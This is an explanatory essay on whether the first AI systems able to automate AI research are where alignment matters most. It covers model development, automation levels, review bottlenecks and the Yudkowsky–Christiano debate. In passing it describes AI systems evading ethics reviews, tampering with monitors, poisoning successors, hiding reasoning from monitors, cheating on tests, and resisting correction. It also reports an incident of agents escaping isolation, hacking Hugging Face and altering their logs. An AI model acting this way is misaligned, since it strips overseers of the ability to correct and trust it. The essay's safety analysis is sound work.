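# The argument that AI systems able to automate AI research are the ones alignment must get right

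## How AI models are built, and what it means for AI to do the research

Many AI safety researchers think alignment matters most for the first AI systems able to do most AI research. Those systems would build their successors, they would work mostly inside the companies that own them, and their speed would leave people less time to check the results. Alignment here means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking.

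These first automated researchers are often called "pivotal systems". The name implies that success or failure in aligning them largely determines the outcome for every later system. Whether that is true depends a good deal on how companies build AI models and which parts of the work they can automate.

### From an idea to a released model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Work on one begins with ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of ideas about whether a new technique will raise performance, how a system will behave on a new test, or what causes some odd behaviour. Someone has to rank these ideas, because every trial uses computing power ("compute") that another trial could have used.

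Staff test the better candidates in small experiments. They write and debug code, gather or generate data, train one small model with the proposed change and another without it, and compare the two. Small models cost little to train, and with some care their results help predict what a large one will do.

Pretraining is the first stage of the full-size run. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, usually many billions of them. It predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the predictions slightly better. The remaining error is called the "loss". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text, and as a useful way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.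 Engineers monitor a large run as it proceeds, using rules of thumb and stepping in when something starts to go wrong.

A pretrained model can continue a piece of text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable one, largely through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and further training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. According to Kaplan, post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Much of the deliberate work of alignment therefore happens during this stage.

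AI systems already do a good part of the training work at this stage. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. It describes companies using language models on a massive scale to filter training data, grade solutions and supply judgements for safety training. One participant from a frontier company had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which a model attempts its tasks. An older model's bad judgement could therefore carry over to a newer model through the training material, well before any AI system does research unaided.

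The company next evaluates the model, testing it for ability and for dangerous or unintended behaviour, then decides whether to release it. The company can start using the model before making that decision. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start working with a new model before the public can. This is called internal deployment, which means a company's use of its own AI models for its own work, often before or without public release.

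In practice, development is less orderly than this sequence suggests. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks that make up research at a frontier company, modeled on O*NET, the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. It sorts them into six categories based on the research cycle rather than by stage of model development, because work such as writing code for experiments occurs at several stages and the training process is messier than the terms "pretraining" and "post-training" suggest. One category covers operational work: monitoring training runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the public service stable.

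### Engineering and research judgement

Some of this work is engineering and some is research judgement, and almost all of the argument depends on the difference. Toner and colleagues match the two kinds of work to the two main technical roles at AI companies. Research engineers write the code for experiments, make sure it does not crash, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and collect datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get the compute. Choosing ideas at the start is nearly all judgement, while pretraining is mostly engineering once someone has settled the recipe. Evaluation involves both, because running a test is engineering, but deciding what to test for or whether to believe a good score takes judgement.

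Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* illustrates the range with the stages of a career. A new employee fixes a specific fault, such as an export button that does nothing. A more experienced one is given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load. Senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. According to the company, Claude in 2026 could find its own method for solving a loosely described problem and could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it was still far worse than them at choosing goals.

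Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had started an unproductive detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the human or the model had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 was judged better than the human 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 64% of the time. The selection favours the models, because the human had chosen badly in all of these moments. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The test is better evidence of improvement between models than of how any model compares with a good researcher.

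People disagree about how much the remaining gap matters. If progress in AI depends on rare insight into what is worth trying, a system that does only the engineering is a fast assistant, and the pivotal systems may be a long way off. Anthropic replies that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. That seems a fair description of recent years, though Anthropic sells such systems. It also concedes that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce the missing judgement.

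### Degrees of automation

Automating AI R&D means handing the work of building AI (coding, running experiments, choosing ideas) to AI systems. Toner and colleagues count only work that improves the capabilities of AI systems as AI R&D, while Chan and colleagues also include safety and security research. Chan and colleagues suspect that the automation of safety work may lag behind that of other AI R&D, because safety is harder to measure.

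Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5 according to how much of it current AI systems do.

| Level | Name | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of text | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
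| 3 | Collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and fit the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

A code assistant that suggests the next few lines is at about level 2. Level 4 requires an agent, an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computer cluster. An OpenAI employee's account in Scribner (2026), *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, fits level 4 fairly well. The employee says the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct.

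These ratings apply to single tasks, and Epoch AI admits that they are subjective. A system could score 5 on debugging and 1 on setting a research programme, so it also matters which tasks have reached the upper levels. Toner and colleagues divide the work into four kinds, in rough order of increasing difficulty: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. An automated AI researcher, in the usual sense, can do most of a human researcher's work without step-by-step direction, including much of the ideation. A system that designs its successor unaided would need to reach level 5 in every kind of work that the successor requires. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for ideation or for strategy and leadership. They warn that evidence of progress in these areas may not appear until shortly before full automation, and suggest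 measuring how quickly AI advances through the easier kinds of work as a partial substitute.

Another way to grade systems is by how much they accelerate the labour of AI research, as the forum post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* does. This differs from how much they accelerate AI progress as a whole, because researchers who get through twice as much work do not also have twice as much compute for their experiments.

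Recursive self-improvement is at the top of any of these ladders. It is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, with little or no human work. The *Technical primer* of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) (November 2026) reserves the term for full automation with no human intervention. Some companies apply it to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, the Associated Press reported in *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). In that looser sense, it is not new. The computer scientist John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

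The argument about pivotal systems depends on a sense between these two. An AI system that did most of the research, while a few people approved results they only partly understood, would already greatly influence what its successor was like. AISI makes the general point that a model's influence over its successor grows as AI systems do more of the research.

### From Good's conjecture to coding agents

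Discussion of machines that do AI research goes back at least to Alan Turing in 1951. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a 2024 study from Epoch AI, cites Turing as an early example. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist and contemporary of Turing, gave the classic statement of the idea in 1964, writing that the first smarter-than-human machine would bring an "intelligence explosion", in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones again. Good said the benefits depended on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which is recognisably the alignment problem.

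For decades the argument stayed abstract, because no existing program could do a researcher's job. By Anthropic's account, its staff wrote code by hand until 2023, and for the next two years they pasted in short snippets from chatbots. In 2025 coding agents began to write and edit whole files, and by 2026 agents could run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. Meanwhile, companies had begun to plan for automated research. OpenAI based its 2023 Superalignment programme on the hope of building an automated alignment researcher, and later announced a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that such a system was a few years away.

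According to ratings by Claude models, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic published the ratings in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported them in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Outside evaluators at the nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

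### The kinds of evidence

The claim about pivotal systems combines logic, forecasts and facts about a handful of companies, so no one method can test all of it. Reasoning can establish what would follow if AI systems passed their flaws on to their successors, but finding out whether they do takes experiments. Those experiments use models and problems that are smaller or cleaner than the ones at issue. Economic models quantify the feedback loop, but their results depend heavily on quantities that researchers can only estimate roughly. A detailed scenario shows that a course of events is coherent but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

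Surveys reach the people closest to the work, but those people can misjudge their own speed. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output, and the company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Measurements inside companies are the most direct evidence, but they depend on what the companies will show. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Company policies, laws and other documents show what people promised and did in response to the argument, but not whether the argument is right.

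Better data may not end the disagreement either. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or a plateau, and that each group could explain away evidence against its view. They give the example of models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame the software around the model and think better tools will soon fix it. Rapid automation of coding can also be read both ways, since coding tasks may be unusually easy to specify and check. Even if automation has met no major obstacle so far, it may still meet one later.

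## The argument, premise by premise

The case for concentrating on the pivotal systems grew piece by piece, in talks, essays and policy papers from 2023 to 2026. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems that do most AI research speed up the making of their successors.
2. They do this work through internal deployment, before outsiders can examine them.
3. Their research output outgrows what people can review.
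4. Their flaws or aims can shape the systems they build.
5. Safety effort should therefore centre on these systems.

Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, covered most of this argument in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. The fullest joint statement is by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* puts forward all four premises in some form, and its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper addresses its conclusions mainly to governments, however, and other people contributed more to the step to (5).

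### Faster successors

Davidson's case for the first premise starts from the size of the workforce. He was discussing AI that could do all the cognitive work of researchers at a company like Anthropic. A company that had just trained such a system could run copies of it on the chips it had used for training. In Davidson's illustrative calculation, those chips could manage 40 million forward passes a second. A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces one fragment of text. Even if it took a thousand passes to match one second of a researcher's thought, the company would have the equivalent of 40,000 researchers working around the clock, compared with the hundreds of people AI companies had on the same work at the time.

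Davidson thought this labour might make software progress ten times faster. He used the term "software progress" for every source of improvement except additional compute, including better training algorithms, data, prompting and tools. Training algorithms had been getting about 2.5 times more efficient each year, so ten years of gains in one year would multiply their efficiency by 10,000. He compared that to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4 in a year, but starting with AI that already matched the best researchers. He presented this as a real possibility rather than a forecast.

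One objection is that discoveries get harder to find. Davidson answered with a toy example. One AI worker writes three papers in three months, and the findings double the number of copies that the same chips can run. Suppose the next doubling takes four papers. Two workers finish those in two months, so progress has sped up even though research has become harder. If the next doubling takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows. Progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the last, and the evidence Davidson had, from image recognition, was close to that threshold. Researchers have since used economic models to study this condition in much more detail.

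Davidson considered the need for large experiments a stronger objection, since a million extra researchers are of little use if they are all waiting for the same chips. He replied that with abundant labour, researchers could get more from each experiment by catching bugs beforehand, stopping failed runs early and learning more from small trials. Many economists he had spoken to were unconvinced, and some versions of their view would cap the gain at two or three times, however much labour there was. Davidson said nobody knew, because there were few cases in which one input to a science had increased greatly while the others stayed the same.

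Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave a more definite number in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His median guess was that once AI systems matched the top experts in AI research, four or five years of AI progress would happen in a single year. Companies can train models on miniature research tasks, such as getting a small network to a set loss in less time, and a computer can score the results. These tasks also show partial success, which mathematics often doesn't. Patel doubted that such exercises would teach a model to discover something like scaling laws, the regularities that let researchers predict how a model improves with size and data. Greenblatt replied that machine learning has few such deep ideas, and that progress depends more on good intuition about the details of experiments. Patel had long been sceptical of the speed-up,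 but came away thinking it plausible.

The size of the effect is open to dispute, but the rest of the argument requires only that AI research speed up enough, not necessarily tenfold, to shorten the time people have to examine one generation of AI systems before the next arrives.

### Work behind closed doors

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives two commercial reasons why a company might keep its most capable systems in-house. First, AI researchers are a frontier company's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a system that can do their job may be worth more to the company used internally than sold. Second, if the first company to reach very advanced AI stands to take most of the market, a company has reason not to let competitors use its best model before then.

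Stix and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence that this had begun was thin. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These delays establish that a period of private use exists, which is all the second premise requires. They don't show that a company is hoarding a model, since some of the time goes on safety testing, and Stix and colleagues themselves commended OpenAI's caution with Voice Engine.

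A public chatbot comes with filters and limits on its tools. Stix and colleagues pointed out that an internal research system might lack some of those safeguards and might have permission to alter its successor's code, training data or monitoring, because the work calls for it. Outsiders would have little evidence of faster progress, since a company that speeds up through better software need not build a new data centre that anyone could notice. Davidson warned that a company may also cut corners for fear that a rival is about to pull ahead, because it can estimate how much compute its rivals will have but not how good their algorithms are.

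According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current rules require very little disclosure about how companies use AI systems internally, and most obligations begin when a company releases a system. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety in 2024, proposed that companies publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they have a product to launch. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest going further by having independent evaluators test systems before internal deployment, or by placing auditors inside companies. Legislation could make this premise false more easily than the other three.

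### More output than people can read

According to Stix and colleagues, good practice in early 2025 was for a human engineer to review and approve code written by AI. They warned that AI might soon produce code too fast for engineers to review. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimated how far human review could fall behind.

If 10,000 AI agents each produce 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), together they produce nearly a trillion (10^12) tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through 600 million words a week, or somewhat under 100 million (10^8) a day averaged over seven days. Counting each word as one token, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. Lermen then assumes the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven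 months. After four years, the ratio would be about a million.

Some of the inputs are generous. The speed of 1,000 tokens a second comes from an Nvidia report on an openly available model, and the calculation assumes that agents waiting for results free their chips for other agents. Even at a tenth of that speed, the agents would write a thousand times more than the people could read.

The larger problem with the calculation is that nobody supervises research by reading all of it. A laboratory director with 1,000 staff does not read their notebooks, let alone follow their every thought, and much of what an agent writes is like thinking aloud. People could read a sample, read summaries, or have other AI systems do the first review. Each of these would help a great deal, but each relies on an assumption that may not hold for the systems in question.

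Sampling works well for common faults. If the day's trillion tokens are divided into passages of 1,000 tokens, the 1,000 readers can open about 100,000 of the billion passages. They would see a fault that affects one passage in 10,000 about ten times a day. But if the only sign of sabotage is in a single passage, their chance of opening it is one in 10,000. They can improve the odds by focusing on the work that matters most, such as changes to the successor's training data, but then they have to know in advance where a harmful change would be, and they still have to recognise it.

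Summaries have to be extremely short to close the gap. At 10,000 to one, a million tokens, the length of several novels, becomes about a hundred words, and whoever writes those words decides what people find out. Some companies use monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag anything suspicious, which gives people more information than the finished work does. Lermen notes that models do not always write down the reasoning they use, and that researchers are developing models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. An automated researcher looking for efficiency might adopt such a design for its successor, which would make the monitor useless.

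AI reviewers can read everything, and Google DeepMind has proposed a hierarchy in which monitors that need little compute pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. But the reviewers must themselves be reliable, and producing a reliable AI reviewer is one of the aims of alignment research. A company could partly avoid this circularity by using an older model that it understands better, though that model might miss what a more capable one conceals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that until someone shows that AI review is adequate, it can assist human understanding but cannot replace it. Human attention is also a problem, because people who watch an automated process succeed repeatedly tend to stop checking it, as studies of other kinds of automation have found.

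Lermen's arithmetic therefore shows that people cannot read everything, but not that oversight fails. A better measure is the oversight gap, which Chan and colleagues define in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. One test they propose is to tell an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether the company's ordinary monitoring catches it.

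Cotra points out a connection with the first premise. She would like companies to report the share of their code changes that AI systems both mostly write and mostly review. She argues that requiring people to approve everything limits how fast progress can go, so a very large speed-up requires AI systems to do most of the approving too. A company therefore probably cannot keep careful human review and still get the full speed-up.

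### Flaws that carry over

A new frontier model usually starts pretraining with random weights, so it does not directly inherit its predecessor's character. Anything that carries over must come through training data, code, scores or design decisions. The fourth premise is that an AI system doing most of the research would influence all of these.

Some of that influence could be accidental, as when an older model's bad judgement gets into a newer one's training material. Davidson was more worried about deliberate interference, in which slightly misaligned systems "poison" development so that later generations are misaligned too. The result could be a misaligned system far more capable than people.

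Stix and colleagues describe hypothetically how a system might come to do this. A company tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, and the impressed developers give it more computing power and more freedom. It then meets obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and attempts to change its goal. Each time it quietly gets around one, the research goes better and training rewards the behaviour. Eventually the system routinely evades oversight and may tamper with its monitors, or with safety research that could expose it or its successors. The story is coherent, but it requires that nobody notice training is rewarding the evasions, and a company that looked for them might catch them early.

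Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an incident from 2026 as a sign of the wider danger. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 internal agents to cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. This is strong evidence that agents can escape their intended limits together, but it isn't direct evidence about whether they would use that freedom to shape a successor.

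Influence over successors could be a reason for hope as well as alarm. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt describes a "Basin of Good Deference". If the first systems that people rely on are aligned, competent and wise enough, they will make their successors more so, and those successors will do the same for the next generation. The first systems would not have to be perfect. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but much less sure how hard it is to get into. He thinks poor first systems could lead straight to catastrophe. With good ones, he guesses, without experimental evidence, that the chance of managing the later risks is above 90%, even with only a month or so of lead over other dangers.

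### Two feedback loops

A system can be influential without deserving most of the safety effort. The conclusion follows only if work on these systems can also succeed and would do more good than work on something else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a simple model of why that might be so.

The capability frontier is the capability level of the most capable AI system a developer has built. The safety range is the set of capability levels at which people know how to make systems safe. If the frontier moves beyond the safety range, the developer has a system that nobody knows how to make safe.

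AI labour can advance both the safety range and the capability frontier. In the capability feedback loop, AI systems do research that makes AI more capable, and the more capable systems do more of that research. In the safety feedback loop, safe AI systems help with alignment research, cybersecurity, monitoring and risk assessment, which lets people safely use more capable systems that can help further. The safety loop can succeed by outpacing the capability loop, extending the safety range before the frontier gets there, or by restraining it, for instance if AI systems help people see a danger clearly enough to stop. Carlsmith fears a world in which only the capability loop gets AI labour. Alignment research would then go only as fast as a small number of human researchers could do it, while AI systems sped up capabilities research.

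The best time to use AI for safety would be what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when systems are capable enough to transform safety work but cannot yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, they might do best to slow it then, because each month would allow a great deal of AI-assisted safety work. Carlsmith does not insist on this, since slowing down earlier might make it easier to slow down later, and a company that races toward dangerous capabilities while promising to slow down at the last moment is hard to believe.

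Cotra sees a similar opportunity, and says the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely on AI systems to help make future ones safe. She imagines perhaps twelve months between the automation of AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence, during which each generation would help align the next. She also hopes people will pause or slow down, because twelve months is too short.

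In Greenblatt's version, if developers are going to hand off safety research, meaning that they let AI systems do and judge it without checking it in full, they should choose systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed. Such systems are less likely than more capable ones to be scheming (covertly pursuing aims of their own) and are easier to oversee, and they might still work more than 30 times as fast as people. Greenblatt considers a rushed handoff hugely risky and would much prefer more time, but thinks it may be the best option if no more time is available.

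All three proposals fail if the sweet spot does not exist. Systems good enough to transform alignment research might already be good enough to overpower people, or progress might be so fast that the useful period lasts only days. Cotra adds that the first automated researchers could be brilliant at making AI more capable but poor at everything else, which would give people advance warning of the danger but no useful help. For reasons like these, some researchers think that people must make radical progress on alignment before AI labour can safely contribute much, which would make it a mistake to put most of the effort into the first automated researchers.

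### Three meanings of "pivotal"

People who call these systems pivotal may mean that safety work on them has the most leverage, that the systems are the most dangerous anyone will build, or that they are the last chance to get alignment right. These three claims rest on different premises.

| What "pivotal" means | 1. Faster successors | 2. Internal deployment | 3. Review falls behind | 4. Flaws or aims carry over | What else must be true |
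|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most leverage | Helpful | Dispensable | Helpful | Essential | Work done beforehand can improve these systems |
| Most danger | Helpful | Essential | Essential | Dispensable | These systems can do grave harm, and later ones face better safeguards |
| Last chance | Helpful | Helpful | Essential | Essential | The resulting system can prevent correction |

Leverage depends most on the fourth premise. If good and bad traits carry over from one generation to the next, improving one generation improves several, and would do so even if the company did all its work in public. This does not require a single decisive moment. Carlsmith warns that talk of "pivotal acts", meaning single actions that rescue the situation, can mislead, because safety might come from a very large number of modest improvements by many people and systems.

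The claim that the first automated researchers are the most dangerous AI systems does not depend on their influence over successors, because a system with broad access and little supervision could steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or sabotage a data centre. But their successors would be more capable, so it is hard to see why the first ones should be the most dangerous. The claim makes sense only if people will be much better prepared by the time those successors arrive. By contrast, Greenblatt wants to rely on these early systems partly because they are safer than what comes next. Someone can therefore accept that the first automated researchers offer the most leverage but deny that they pose the most danger.

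The last-chance claim is the most demanding premise. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the claim is that if people build a final automated alignment researcher and then step back, building it is the last alignment work they do. Speed matters little in that version, because people have already left the process. Lermen gives speed a larger role and adds the crucial condition that the resulting system could resist being corrected, retrained or replaced.

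One can focus on early systems without accepting any of that. A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog prioritizes early human-level AI, but according to the plan, if such a system were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal the problem before the harm occurred. Developers could then try again.

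## Whether any one generation of AI is the only chance to get alignment right

A "critical try" is an attempt at alignment whose failure nobody can repair, because the resulting system can prevent correction. If there is only one critical try, and it falls on the first AI systems able to do most AI research, then those systems are the last chance to get alignment right. People who agree that AI could be catastrophic disagree about whether there is only one critical try and whether it falls on those systems.

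### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case that alignment gets only one critical try in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 MIRI essay. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from systems too weak to do lasting harm, but that at some point somebody will run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned, and nobody would survive a bad enough mistake to learn from it. He thinks alignment is possible, and expects that with a hundred years and unlimited retries people would find out which ideas work, as they do in other sciences. He thinks they will have neither, because about two years after one developer can destroy the world, several others will be able to.

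Several of his examples of a dangerous system involve building microscopic machines, but one is a system that can break into computers and use them to build something smarter than itself. An automated AI researcher might be able to do that before it could do anything more exotic, so the argument applies to such systems in particular.

The argument also requires that success before the point of no return be poor evidence of success after it. Yudkowsky argues that developers can't let a system do lethal things and penalise it afterwards, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Machine learning researchers call such a change in conditions a distribution shift. Some faults may not appear until the shift happens. A system that would seize power if it could has no reason to try while it is sure to lose, so in the laboratory it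 may behave just like a system that would never try.

Yudkowsky roughly guesses that if the alignment problems of superintelligence appeared one by one as systems became more capable, deceiving the developers would come about halfway down the list. Half of the problems would then appear only after systems had begun to hide things. He also expects many problems to arrive together, by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and the invention of farming did not upset that. Much later, a rapid burst of technology brought contraception along with many other inventions, and people began to act against what evolution had selected them for.

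Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, brought the argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they imagine testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a good dictator by making him the pretend dictator of a town. His good behavior there would prove little, because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job. Developers could try to fool an AI system into believing it had a real chance to take over, but they would then be testing only a system that isn't smart enough to detect the deception.

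Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an AI system's successors will probably differ from it internally. If AI systems redesign their successors, people can apply what they learned from the earlier systems to the later ones only by relying on an untested theory of how AI minds change.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Newtonian mechanics to illustrate how far good evidence can mislead. The theory made superb predictions, with only small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, to suggest a problem. Anyone who had relied on it to send a package at close to the speed of light would still have failed. The example shows that a well-tested theory can break down in new conditions, but not how often that happens. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers who understand their subject well sometimes succeed the first time, but they think AI researchers have nothing like that understanding.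 A lot therefore depends on how much researchers can learn beforehand and how abruptly conditions change.

### Learning from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that AI systems could disempower people abruptly and for good, and that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accuses Yudkowsky of shifting from that claim to a different one, that developers can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before the critical try. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot, because they can build small models of alignment failures, set standards for understanding a model's internals that nobody can yet meet, and work on open theoretical questions.

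He also doubts that conditions will change abruptly. Developers keep training as systems improve, so the conditions at each stage resemble those of the stage before. He sees no threshold at which AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself", and expects AI systems to help with alignment research in small ways, such as suggesting ideas and finding problems in them, long before they can double the pace of AI research. By then, he thinks they will greatly accelerate alignment research too. Since he wrote, AI systems have gradually taken over research work, starting with coding. This supports his account of the period before the critical try, but is little evidence of what happens once a system can resist correction.

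Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die, and if they solve it, they can study whatever problems come later. This answers Yudkowsky's guess about the order of problems, provided that researchers know whether they have succeeded. If a system has learned to pass their tests by deceiving them, its results may look the same as an honest system's, and they may move on without having solved deception.

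Christiano also thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection, because developers can choose what to select for. If people had been bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human ability. He expects breeding could stop working far beyond that range, even if the smartest of the friendly people were running it.

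Christiano is still worried about the outcome, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less. In his view, a company might fail at the critical try because it never did experiments it could have done.

In another part of their supplement, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that alignment can be corrected gradually. They write that their argument doesn't depend on fast progress, and that the catastrophe in their book comes from AI systems not far beyond human ability. They argue that however long developers have to study weak systems, those systems will still differ in many critical ways from the first one powerful enough to be a point of no return. They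 don't demand perfect alignment, but they think a system could act nicely 95% of the time and still bring about a disaster.

Discussion of Christiano's reply in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raised the more practical difficulty that AI might improve gradually until it can do research on its own and then jump to superintelligence. In that case, developers would find it hard to stop at the kind of system Greenblatt would rely on, one that can do research but isn't yet much more competent than people.

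### A chain of successors

A Lawfare review of the book said that Yudkowsky and Soares had left questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman system. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a direct reply to the book, answers that people would never have to align a superintelligence themselves. They would align a system about as capable as they are. That system would align a slightly more capable successor, which would do the same in turn, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

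In the more demanding version of this story, people first build AI systems as trustworthy as the best human researchers, even when nothing limits what the systems can do. Companies could then run 10,000 of them at ten times human speed. That would supply 100,000 researcher-years of work in one year, but only ten years of consecutive work. This limit matters if alignment needs many ideas that each build on the last.

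Few people would pass such a test of trustworthiness, so the essay also has a less demanding version. Developers start with agents that reliably follow instructions on machine learning projects that would take a human expert 12 months and whose results people can still check. They ask these agents to build a system that will follow instructions on 24-month projects. That system then builds one that people can trust with work in other fields, such as leadership or diplomacy. Each step has to be small enough for the current agents to complete. The essay calls this a "basin of instruction following", which closely resembles Greenblatt's idea that good early systems would make their successors better.

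An agent that can handle only 12-month projects needs some way to train a successor that can handle 24-month ones. Many such agents could jointly grade one successor's work, or they could set it problems whose answers they already know, such as forecasting questions drawn from historical records. The second method would reward accurate forecasts, but a system that forecasts accurately might still be dishonest about research whose answers nobody knows yet.

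To the objection that a series of small steps only disguises the great leap Yudkowsky warns about, the essay replies that the AI labour available for oversight grows along with the capability of the systems that need it. It concedes that early systems in the chain might already be able to take over, for example by training successors to obey them. But to do so, they would have to disobey instructions on a task much like the ones they trained on. Such a task is a smaller change from training than being put in charge of an army and told to do what they think best.

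Critics concentrated on the first link. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued in the book that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such a system before the problem is solved. Part of the reason, according to a passage from their online resources quoted in *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, is that direct attempts at a solution tend to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. The reply to the book argues that the task requires agents that people can trust with one-year projects, perhaps thousands of them working together, rather than a genius.

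The forum user Vaniver replied in the comments that such an agent would be a solution to the alignment problem, so the essay assumed what it needed to show. At the time, Claude was still cheating on one-hour programming tasks. Software can often detect that kind of cheating, but no comparable check can tell whether a proposed change to an AI system makes it more obedient or merely better at avoiding oversight. The essay's author answered that the first system needn't be much smarter than people or do much more work than they can evaluate, and that nobody has good reason to be confident either way about whether it would scheme.

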